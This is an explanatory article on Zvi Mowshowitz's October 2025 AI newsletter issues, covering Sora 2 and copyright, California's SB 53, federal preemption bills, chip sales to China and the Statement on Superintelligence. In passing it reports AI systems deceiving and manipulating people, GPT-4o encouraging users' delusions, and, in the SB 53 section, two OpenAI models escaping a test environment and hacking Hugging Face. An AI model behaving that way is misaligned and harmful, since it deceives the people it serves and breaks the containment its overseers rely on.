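# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI Roundups in October 2025

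## The newsletter and its October 2025 issues

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes the Substack newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which is mostly about artificial intelligence. Each week he publishes a numbered digest, such as *AI #136: A Song and Dance*, which covers recent product launches, research papers, company deals, draft laws and online arguments, with his opinion on nearly all of them. He also posts the issues on LessWrong, a forum whose members were debating the dangers of advanced AI well before ChatGPT appeared. An audio feed, *LessWrong posts by zvi*, has narrated versions.

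Counting back weekly from #136 puts the first issue in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The series was still weekly in February 2026, when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #155: Welcome to Recursive Self-Improvement* about the week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Mowshowitz writes a great deal. The audio feed lists a post for every weekday from 1 to 27 October 2025 except the 22nd, and on the 23rd he mentioned having discussed OpenAI's new browser the day before. Some of these posts have little to do with AI and cover medical research, environmental permitting and assorted general news. The narration of #137 runs for more than an hour and 45 minutes.

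His readers include people who build the systems he writes about. In #136 he defended the way Anthropic measures misbehaviour in its models, then added that if he was wrong about this, "a bunch of you are reading this", and told them to stop. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, interviewed him for a record tenth time in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom, and Why China is Refusing H20s* (2025) and assumed that he needed no introduction. For his eleventh appearance, *Pick Your Poison*, the podcast billed him as the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. Labenz calls him a friend, so I would discount the praise somewhat. It probably means more that the people he criticises answer him, as two did that autumn, and that another writer, Raymond Douglas, borrowed the structure of the weekly issues for a monthly roundup.

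### How an issue works

*AI #136*, dated 2 October, has 25 headings, 18 of which recur in *AI #139* three weeks later. Many are running jokes whose meaning isn't obvious to a newcomer. Useful things people have done with chatbots go under "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", and failures under "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Employment news goes under "They Took Our Jobs", investment under "Show Me the Money", legislation under "The Quest for Sane Regulations", and semiconductors and data centres under "Chip City". The order is roughly products, money, law, the question of whether AI will kill everyone, and then jokes.

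Each heading covers a series of entries in which Mowshowitz links to or quotes something and then gives his verdict, in anything from a line to a page. When Walmart's chief executive warned that AI would change literally every job, Mowshowitz replied: "No it isn't, but it's 2025, you can just say things." He gave much more space to GDPval, a new OpenAI test made up of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to GDP. Human experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored well ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5 and close to parity with the professionals.

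Mowshowitz called GDPval the most important new benchmark in a while and credited OpenAI for publishing a test that a competitor won. The human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so he thought the choice of graders might matter a lot, though he expected the disagreements to average out over a thousand tasks. (Random disagreements would, but not a preference that all the graders share, such as one for tidy formatting.) He also warned that an AI that won half of its comparisons would still not equal a human at those tasks, because its failures are more often stupid or catastrophic, and more likely to happen all at once.

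Mowshowitz's entry on radiologists builds on Deena Mousa's article in the magazine *Works in Progress* about why hospitals still employ them when software can read scans. Part of her answer was that diagnosis takes up only about 36% of their time. Mowshowitz calculated that if a third of the job were automated, employment would still rise as long as the total amount of work grew by more than half. This holds only while the other two thirds can't be automated, and he doubted that would be long.

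Mowshowitz gives stories too big for an entry their own posts, and the weekly issue serves partly as an index to them. In #136 he referred readers to two earlier posts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new model, and announced one for the next day on OpenAI's video app Sora. He also promised a post the following week on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The audio feed lists no post under that name up to 27 October, so a post he promises may not appear on schedule.

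Some issues are too long even for this arrangement. In *AI #121 Part 1: New Connections*, Mowshowitz explained that he had hit a soft limit on length, was splitting the issue in two, and would raise the bar for inclusion to keep this from becoming a habit. He split another issue, #138, in October. He says the first half of a split issue is mostly about what AI can do, and the second is mostly about policy and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

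### The month's issues

| Issue | Date (2025) | Lead story | Separate posts around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI #136: A Song and Dance* | 2 October | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the song) and Sora (the dance) | Richard Sutton's interview (29 September); Sonnet 4.5 (30 September, 1 October); Sora (3 October) |
| *AI #137: An OpenAI App For That* | 9 October | OpenAI's deals and products, including apps inside ChatGPT | The Curve, an AI conference (7 October); the annual *State of AI Report* (10 October) |
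| *AI #138*, Part 1: *The People Demand Erotic Sycophants*; Part 2: *Watch Out For Documents* | 16 and 17 October | OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults; policy and alignment in Part 2 | OpenAI's legal demands on its critics (13 October); China's rare earth controls (14 October) |
| *AI #139*: *The Overreach Machines* | 23 October | OpenAI's browser, Atlas | Whether AI is a bubble (20 October); Andrej Karpathy's interview (21 October); the Statement on Superintelligence (24 October) |
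| *AI #140: Trying To Hold The Line* | 30 October | No single release; opens on chip sales to China and the quarrel over the statement | Questions about the statement (27 October); OpenAI's recapitalization (31 October) |

OpenAI is the lead story, or part of it, in four of the five issues, and the subject of three of the separate posts. This is partly because the company launched a social network and a browser and changed its corporate form that month. But Mowshowitz also had a running dispute with it. In his 13 October post, the fifteenth in a numbered series about OpenAI, he accused the company of using the courts to harass people who had supported SB 53, California's new AI safety law.

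### His view of the risk

Mowshowitz can sound like an enthusiast in his product entries. He called Sonnet 4.5 a very good model and made it his default for most questions. He was delighted when the mathematician Scott Aaronson got a key step of a proof from GPT-5. He loved Sora's video generator but deplored the app around it.

Mowshowitz objects to superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In his 24 October post, he wrote that if anyone builds it under present conditions, everyone on the planet will probably die. He had signed the statement against building it. He would accept superintelligence once the risk of death, and of humans losing control over the future, had become very low, and he said explicitly that he did not mean zero.

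Part of the reasoning appears in #136, where he followed up reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. Mowshowitz argued that as AI becomes more capable, each failure does more damage, until one is irreversible and may leave nobody alive to learn from it. Earlier failures teach useful lessons, but the last test happens in conditions that no earlier test reproduced, so the usual fixes fail just when they are needed. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, had praised the book but objected that it distinguishes too sharply between the periods before and after superintelligence. Following Soares, Mowshowitz answered that the problem remains even if progress is perfectly smooth, because testing a system and deploying it are still different situations.

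The crux is how much the earlier lessons carry over, and Mowshowitz was a little more hopeful about this than Soares. He agreed that the default approach to using AI for alignment research was hopeless, but thought there might be others that weren't. In *AI #139* he also conceded a mistake by his own side, the rationalist movement that grew up around LessWrong. Its members had correctly predicted that AIs would deceive and manipulate, but had wrongly expected them to hold back until they were capable enough to get away with it. Instead, AIs misbehaved early and in plain view, which Mowshowitz considered very lucky. For example, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model encouraged some users' delusions.

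An optimist could take that concession further and argue that if problems show up while they are small, fixing them one by one may work after all. Mowshowitz replied that society can notice and patch over damage that has already happened, but then tends to assume that the underlying problem is gone. Much of his policy writing depends on this claim, which is as much about institutions as about machines.

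The same view explains why his praise for a product is never support for its maker. In #140 he contrasted OpenAI's pursuit of consumers with Anthropic's pursuit of business customers, then described both companies as ships headed to the same place.

### How far to trust the method

Mowshowitz campaigns on AI as well as reporting on it. He signed the statement, and in his post on the AI bubble he suggested that readers worried about extinction consider donating to Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. He is open about this, so readers can easily allow for it, but the weaknesses in how he gathers evidence require more attention.

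Mowshowitz often polls his followers. In #136 he asked which models they were using. A majority of respondents preferred Sonnet 4.5 for coding, while GPT-5 kept a modest lead for everything else. He called the sample biased, and it is, since the respondents follow an AI newsletter writer. Another poll in that issue concerned "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted in 2023 that they would be largely eliminated by 2025. A large majority of respondents thought he had been wrong, though the poll measured only their opinions, not how often the models hallucinated. Mowshowitz agreed with them but thought the prediction was closer than its critics allowed.

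Much of his product coverage is also second-hand. On 9 October he reported hearing great things about Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but said he had not found time to try either.

Readers catch some of Mowshowitz's errors in the comments. After he described Neon, an app that paid users 30 cents a minute for recordings of their phone calls, a LessWrong reader objected that the entry should have said the company had already leaked everyone's data. The next issue covered the leak.

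Richard Sutton made a more serious complaint. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward, and he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models are a dead end. Mowshowitz covered the interview on 29 September in his usual format for podcasts, paraphrasing each point and nesting his commentary underneath. He admitted near the top that he had failed to keep to this format and that much of the post had become quotation followed by astonishment. Sutton responded on Twitter that the post misread him too badly to take seriously, though he partly blamed his own lack of clarity.

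Mowshowitz printed the complaint in #136, called it highly reasonable, and regretted that Sutton had not specified the errors. He also observed that most commenters on LessWrong and Substack had understood the interview much as he had. This is weak support for his reading, since those commenters are his own readers and many probably encountered Sutton's argument through his summary. Nobody could settle the matter without particulars from Sutton, but readers can check the transcript, which Mowshowitz linked.

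Mowshowitz's fault in writing about Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, was mainly bad manners. In #136 he treated an essay of Krier's with respect. In the essay, Krier imagined AI agents bargaining on everyone's behalf, and Mowshowitz objected that anyone with a veto could hold out for a huge share of the gains. Three weeks later, in *AI #139*, he introduced another of Krier's arguments as an example of very smart people saying dumb things because their job or peace of mind depends on it.

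Krier had been summarising a paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It uses Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of activities that resist automation to take up a growing share of an economy's costs. Krier took this to mean that even if machines did 99% of tasks with infinite productivity, the hard final 1% would set the pace of growth. Mowshowitz answered with a toy economy in which 100 people do 100 tasks. If AI automates 99 of them, all 100 people can work on the one that remains. For them all to stay employed at a decent wage, the economy has to grow to 10,000 tasks, with AI doing 9,900. The final 1% would therefore limit growth only after the economy had expanded roughly a hundredfold, and only if automation stopped at 99%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people who lose their jobs can do the remaining work, which Krier had described as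 essential and difficult.

Krier pushed back hard and built an interactive app to illustrate comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. In #140 Mowshowitz apologised for his tone, which he put down to frustration at meeting the same argument so often, but stood by the substance. This time he also set out the conditions under which he thinks the principle protects human wages, though he expects them to fail. Computing power and people must both be in limited supply. There must be enough productive work to occupy all the machines and still leave plenty for humans. People and AIs must also not be competing for the same resources to stay alive or keep running.

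## Sora 2: the video model, copyright and the social app

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, an AI model that generates short videos with sound, and an iPhone app called Sora for sharing them. At first the app was invitation-only and limited to the US and Canada. Users scrolled through a feed of AI-generated videos about ten seconds long and could remix each other's clips. They could also record their face and voice once and then appear in any scene, a feature OpenAI called a cameo. Meta had announced a similar feed, Vibes, a few days earlier.

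Mowshowitz's post of 3 October gave three separate verdicts. He loved the video generator, thought the copyright policy amounted to ignoring the law, and told OpenAI not to be evil about the social network. He relied mostly on other people's reports, though he got access in time to try a few prompts. (A stray line in the post still says he had none.)

### The video generator

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists more accurate physics, synchronised audio and better control among the model's improvements. Mowshowitz thought, based on early reactions, that OpenAI had delivered on its promises. He warned that the company had cherry-picked its examples and that the clips on social media were also unrepresentative, because people share the funniest and the most blatantly infringing ones. His own results were impressive but less reliable. The filter rejected his request for a time lapse of a Dyson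 sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star, set to uplifting music.

Mowshowitz worried less than many commentators about propaganda made with deepfakes, which are realistic fake footage of real people. He thought misinformation depends more on demand than on supply, because people want material that supports their side, whatever the format. He was more concerned that anyone could now dismiss real footage as fake. He had already stopped presuming that videos on Twitter were real.

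Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI with keeping real people out of videos unless they consented, and thought the company was, if anything, too cautious. His assessment was too generous, at least about people who had died, since AP (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down on videos of figures such as Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

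### Copyright

The copyright dispute involves both copying works to train a model and generating videos of the characters in them. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), published by a Harvard law journal, treats these as separate questions of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Mowshowitz had no doubt that OpenAI had trained on copyrighted material. When one user asked for gameplay from *Cyberpunk 2077* with a particular tank and character, Sora recreated a side mission from the game. The video included the terrain, the voices and the name of the gang the player fights for, none of which were in the prompt. He was "totally fine" with the training and thought it was plausibly legal. As he understood the rulings on books, a company may train on a copy it owns, but its model may not reproduce the text at length. He didn't know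 how this would apply to video, since OpenAI can't buy some recordings.

Sora could imitate *South Park*, including the voices, well enough that Mowshowitz thought someone might make a whole episode with it. Copyright normally gives the owner control over such derivative works. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many users' videos of cartoon characters would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits.

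The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI would allow copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. The company would not accept an opt-out covering all of a studio's or artist's work, and instead sent some talent agencies a link for reporting violations. Recognisable public figures would appear only if they gave permission.

Mowshowitz thought characters should be opt-in too. Copyright requires whoever uses a work to get permission, so an owner's silence can't count as consent. He also thought it unreasonable to make owners find and report infringing clips one by one. He hoped most owners would tolerate non-commercial fan videos, but he wanted them to decide. He said OpenAI should at least offer an easy blanket opt-out and do its best to tell every owner about it.

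Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers how the filters were working. One replied that the filters stopped most attempts to use characters from Disney and other big studios, but worked inconsistently for smaller copyright owners. If that was typical, the burden of opting out fell mainly on the owners least able to sue.

One reply Mowshowitz quoted described the policy as an opening bid that OpenAI never expected copyright owners to accept. Early YouTube had tolerated infringement and negotiated later, and it might have done worse if it had policed itself from the start. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning for a startup but not for a company of OpenAI's size, and he feared the policy would turn the public against AI.

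A reader extended the analogy in the comments on Mowshowitz's Substack. Google Video had worked hard to cooperate with copyright owners and lost to YouTube, whose breakout hits were copyrighted clips. Google eventually gave up and bought YouTube. The reader expected the winners in AI video to push the law as hard as YouTube had. But American law protects sites that host users' uploads, provided they remove infringing ones on request, and a copyright lawyer in the same comments doubted that this protection would extend to OpenAI, which was generating the videos itself.

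The policy lasted three days. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, the film studios' trade association objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility. On 3 October, the same day as Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that copyright owners would get controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and could forbid any use of their characters. He said many of them were excited about "interactive fan fiction", and he planned to share revenue with those who took part.

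In *AI #137*, on 9 October, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had "decided to instead follow the law", and considered the issue dealt with. He also praised OpenAI for quickly fixing a rule he had called toxic, under which anyone who deleted a Sora account also lost their ChatGPT account and couldn't sign up again with the same email address or phone number.

He guessed that OpenAI had given in for a mixture of reasons. The copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World argued in *Sam Altman switches from opt out to opt in for copyright owners* (2025) that OpenAI had orchestrated the controversy for publicity. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Government that the company had followed a "thoughtful, deliberative process" and consulted rightsholders.

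In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in it. The opt-out rule probably did little to pressure Disney into the deal, because by Mowshowitz's account Sora was already blocking Disney's characters at launch.

### Altman's four principles

Mowshowitz argued against the feed by comparing it to television, which he considered the best example of a moral panic that proved essentially correct. He thought the warnings about violence were wrong, but that television did displace other activities and help companies manipulate children. He thought it obvious that an algorithmic feed of short videos was worse than television, and that an AI-generated one optimised for engagement would be worse still. He admitted that nobody had a controlled experiment to measure the harm.

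Altman had some of the same worries. In an earlier blog essay, he had used social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. In *Sora 2*, his launch post, he imagined everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning) and gave four principles for avoiding it. Mowshowitz wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI was following none of them.

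*Long-term satisfaction.* Altman wanted most users, looking back over six months, to feel that Sora had improved their lives. If they didn't, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would discontinue the service if it couldn't fix the problem. Mowshowitz objected that checking on users after six months doesn't optimise for their satisfaction. The product changes radically in that time, so the answers are almost useless for training the feed, and companies fall back on short-term measures. He recalled that Elon Musk had once talked of maximising "unregretted" user minutes on Twitter, and that the word later disappeared. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to bury the results and stop asking if a survey showed that Sora was bad for people.

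*User control.* People were supposed to be able to tell Sora what they wanted to see. Mowshowitz liked this idea so much that he said he would use Instagram more if it offered the same. But he doubted that OpenAI would keep offering this control, because other companies had concluded that users dislike settings and that watching their behaviour works better than asking them. Sora launched with a box where users could type what they were in the mood for, which he conceded was more than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok offered. However, as he understood it, the request lasted only for that session, and users could neither save their preferences nor see what the algorithm had inferred about them. He couldn't test the box because it seemed to work only on iPhones and he has an Android phone. By February 2026, OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) also listed requests to see less of something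 among the feed's ranking signals, a small step towards what he wanted.

Altman called people "natural-born creators" and promised to make creating easy and rewarding. Mowshowitz thought he was wrong about most people, and that they would stop making videos once the novelty wore off and they realised their videos averaged five views.

*Users' goals.* Altman said Sora would show fitness videos to people who wanted to get fit and teach business skills to people who wanted to start a company. Mowshowitz didn't believe OpenAI knew how to do this, or that it would do it even if it knew how. Altman had also left himself a way out by adding that OpenAI would help people who truly just wanted "to doom scroll and be angry".

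Mowshowitz wrote that if Sora became something he wanted his own family to use, he would change his mind and conclude that OpenAI had solved an alignment problem that had seemed to him completely impossible in practice.

### The case for the app

Critics asked why a company that talked of curing cancer was making a video feed. Altman replied that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went into artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He said it was nice to make people smile and earn some money towards computing costs in the meantime, and that people had once asked who needed ChatGPT, too. Mowshowitz thought this a fair defence of the video generator but not of the feed. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that releasing the technology in stages also gives society time to adapt and work out rules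 before it becomes more powerful.

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, called the alarm about short videos a moral panic. He agreed that video is worse than text for running a civilisation, but wasn't sure that short clips were much worse than constant television watching, or that AI slop was worse than human-made slop. He still thought an all-AI feed was a worse product than a mixed one.

The investor Justine Moore argued that Sora was a social network like early Instagram, not a content network like TikTok, and that videos are more entertaining when they star people you know. Mowshowitz replied that Facebook and Instagram also began with friends' posts and then moved away from them. He understood why people wanted to share their lives on those sites, but not why they would keep sending one another ten-second AI videos.

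Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter *Stratechery*, at first agreed with Mowshowitz. He considered Sora a "parlor trick", preferred Vibes, and cited a rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create. The first week's App Store charts changed his mind completely. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he asked whether the rule reflected human nature or merely the difficulty of making things. Sora let people without the time, skill or equipment make videos, and they loved it. Thompson expected much of the result to be terrible, but thought it a blessing that so many more people could be creators. He also thought Instagram had left room for an app built around friends by filling its feed with strangers' videos.

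This is the best answer to Mowshowitz's claim that people are mostly not creators. But Thompson's evidence came from a week when Sora was new and all over the news, so it couldn't show whether people would keep making videos.

Later in the month, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI disputed that Sora was a top-down plan to raise revenue. He said he knew the people who had pushed for it despite resistance inside the company, and that they were artists who wanted to democratise film-making. In *AI #140*, Mowshowitz believed him about who had pushed for Sora, but thought they had succeeded only because OpenAI's culture and circumstances favoured such products.

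### Two small tests

In *AI #137*, Mowshowitz tried two experiments, committing to each before looking at the results. For the first, prompted by claims that the videos on Sora were already getting better, he rated the first 16 posts in his feed. He found them lame and repetitive, with only one better than mildly amusing or visually cool. This is weak evidence of whether quality was improving, since he had no earlier sample to compare them with. He was also the only judge, and had already said he wasn't the target audience.

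The second test was a response to the investor Olivia Moore, who said that Sora videos had taken over her Instagram and TikTok feeds in less than a week. Mowshowitz scrolled through about 50 TikTok posts, not counting advertisements, and was more than 99% confident that none was AI-generated. The posts weren't a random sample, because TikTok had tailored the feed to an account he had used for other subjects, and he was judging by eye. Even in a random sample of 50, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 6%. The test does show that Moore's experience wasn't universal. Mowshowitz concluded that AI videos will take over your feed if you let them, but so will videos of anything else.

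### The forecast and the shutdown

Mowshowitz expected Sora to fade even faster than Google+, Google's failed rival to Facebook, or Clubhouse, an audio chat app that boomed briefly during the pandemic. A social network needs whole groups of friends to join, and he had seen no sign of anyone using Sora socially. He acknowledged that Sora would be very lucrative for OpenAI if he was wrong.

At first he seemed to be. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. But downloads then fell by 32% in December and another 45% in January, to about 1.2 million, according to estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Windows Report's *OpenAI's Sora AI Video App Sees Sharp Drop After Early Success*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports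 that daily users peaked at around a million soon after launch and then fell by more than half, while Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. Its model had also slipped to 19th place on a leaderboard of video generators.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for developers' access. The Sora app lasted less than seven months, compared with almost eight years for Google+. The Disney agreement also collapsed. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, but Altman said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

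The company's explanation was mainly about computing power. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. Altman, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, said he loved Sora but needed to focus resources on the next generation of models and agents. A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, also reported pressure from falling use, copyright problems, competition from Anthropic, and concern inside OpenAI that low-quality videos could damage its brand.

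The drop in use fits Mowshowitz's forecast. But OpenAI never said that the feed was bad for people, and a cheaper product might have survived with half a million daily users. Altman came closest to Mowshowitz's objection in an interview excerpted in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist and Mostly Human CEO Laurie Segall Sits Down*. He said OpenAI had considered moving Sora into ChatGPT but realised that the incentives would have led to "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make".

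OpenAI announced the shutdown six days before even the earliest users could look back on six months with the app, so it also wasn't the one Altman had promised if users' lives didn't improve.

Mowshowitz considered Sora strictly better than Vibes as a product, but thought Meta was counting on its existing users, their data and its skill at advertising. Vibes was apparently still running when OpenAI announced it would close the Sora app, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*.

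## US AI policy and the Statement on Superintelligence

On 29 September 2025, California became the first US state to regulate catastrophic risks from AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Mowshowitz thanked Newsom for "at least some amount of reasonable AI regulation". Over the next month, he wrote about federal bills, chip exports to China, and a public call to ban superintelligence.

### SB 53

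SB 53 requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as AI helping to make biological weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself or escaping human control. If unauthorised access or loss of control causes harm, the company generally has 15 days to tell state regulators, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

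OpenAI had lobbied Newsom to weaken SB 53. It warned that early-stage companies often can't afford to comply, and asked California to exempt any developer that signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted one federal approach instead of a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic (2025) also preferred federal rules, but endorsed the bill because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

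In *OpenAI #14*, Mowshowitz answered that SB 53 was already a compromise and that legislators had since removed its only substantial expense, required outside audits. He thought OpenAI's proposed exemption would leave California with almost no AI safety rules, since a company could sign the EU code without following it. He was right that the law spares small companies, but he wrongly gave the threshold as $500 million of spending on training compute. The threshold is based on revenue.

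In October Nathan Calvin revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed all his communications about SB 53. Calvin works for Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, which had campaigned for the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, and that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then narrow the request. Mowshowitz went through the subpoena's nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. He could see why OpenAI wanted some of the information about Musk, but not how every document about SB 53 was related to Musk.

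The law remains in force. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it by requiring monitoring of models during development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Federal bills and preemption

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the much stricter Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying advanced models until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would test the models. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Mowshowitz called the bill "Serious Business" but put off judging it. As of June 2026, it had not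 advanced beyond referral to a Senate committee.

Other proposals concerned preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, published the full text of a proposed preemption law. Mowshowitz could imagine accepting some version of it if he could trust the federal government to enforce it.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht suggested a bigger trade, in which safety advocates would accept broader preemption in return for federal safety rules for the most advanced models. He argued that safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress both want AI to thrive and understand what good policy looks like. He thought they should make a deal while they still could, because groups that care less about good policy were gaining influence.

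Mowshowitz liked the terms but didn't think there was anyone to make the deal with. The people who seemed to speak for the industry side were Lehane, the investor Marc Andreessen, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. He wrote that their offer "is and always has been nothing", and that they had just tried to force through a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Even if Congress passed a deal, the Trump administration would have to enforce it, and he saw no reason to expect it to.

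Lawmakers have since drafted bills along the lines Leicht suggested. In June 2026, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the proposal would require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September went further, combining preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. But late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing before the midterm elections except perhaps a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs.

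So far Mowshowitz has been right that there would be no deal, but his explanation, which blamed the industry, was incomplete. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed the House draft. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Chips for China

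In late October, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Mowshowitz published *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. The B30A was a planned Nvidia chip reported to offer half the performance of the company's flagship B300 at half the price. He relied on a report by the think tank IFP, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It found that the B30A would have more than 12 times the processing performance of the H20, which the US had already agreed to sell to China. Buyers could compensate for the B30A's lower performance by using more chips, and the resulting supercomputer would cost only about 20% more than an equivalent built with B300s. In the worst case, an American lead in computing power that might have reached 31 to 1 would become a slight Chinese lead.

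He also supported the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for AI chips. Microsoft backed it too.

The Washington Examiner summarised the case for selling Nvidia chips to China: Nvidia would keep its best chips for American customers, Chinese chips were already as good as American ones, and sales would keep China "addicted" to US technology. Mowshowitz replied that Huawei would make only 1–4% as many AI chips as the US that year, and that China would buy all of Huawei's chips whatever the US did. He also thought customers become more attached to AI models than to the chips they run on, so selling Nvidia chips to China would help Chinese models win customers, and China could switch to its own chips later.

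His evidence that China would buy was weaker. He cited a 9% rise in Nvidia's share price, but the same post lists other good news Nvidia announced that Tuesday, including $500 billion in expected revenue. One reader objected that cutting China off could turn a trade war into a real war, as the American oil embargo on Japan had.

The US reportedly blocked sales of the B30A to China, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET's *US Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA B30A AI Chip Sales To China*. But in December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers. Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* calls this far worse than selling H20s but far less bad than selling B30As.

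### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatories when he wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* two days later, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) soon reported more than 50,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited scientists of all time, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

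FLI released a poll at the same time. Mowshowitz described it as showing 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, which leaves 31% who chose neither. But the Center for AI Safety says about two in three US adults thought superintelligence shouldn't be created at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That position is close to the statement's first condition but leaves out the second, and the people who chose it include some who would never want superintelligence. The result suggests most Americans would rather wait, but it doesn't show what they would accept to enforce a ban.

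The statement followed two open letters from 2023.

| Letter | What it asked for | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Didn't sign, but was glad it existed; now regrets this |
| CAIS, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Signed |
| FLI, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until both conditions hold | Signed |

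Mowshowitz now thinks the pause letter did lasting harm. It weakened the effect of the CAIS letter, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years afterwards, opponents also used the pause letter to mock anyone who worried about future AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

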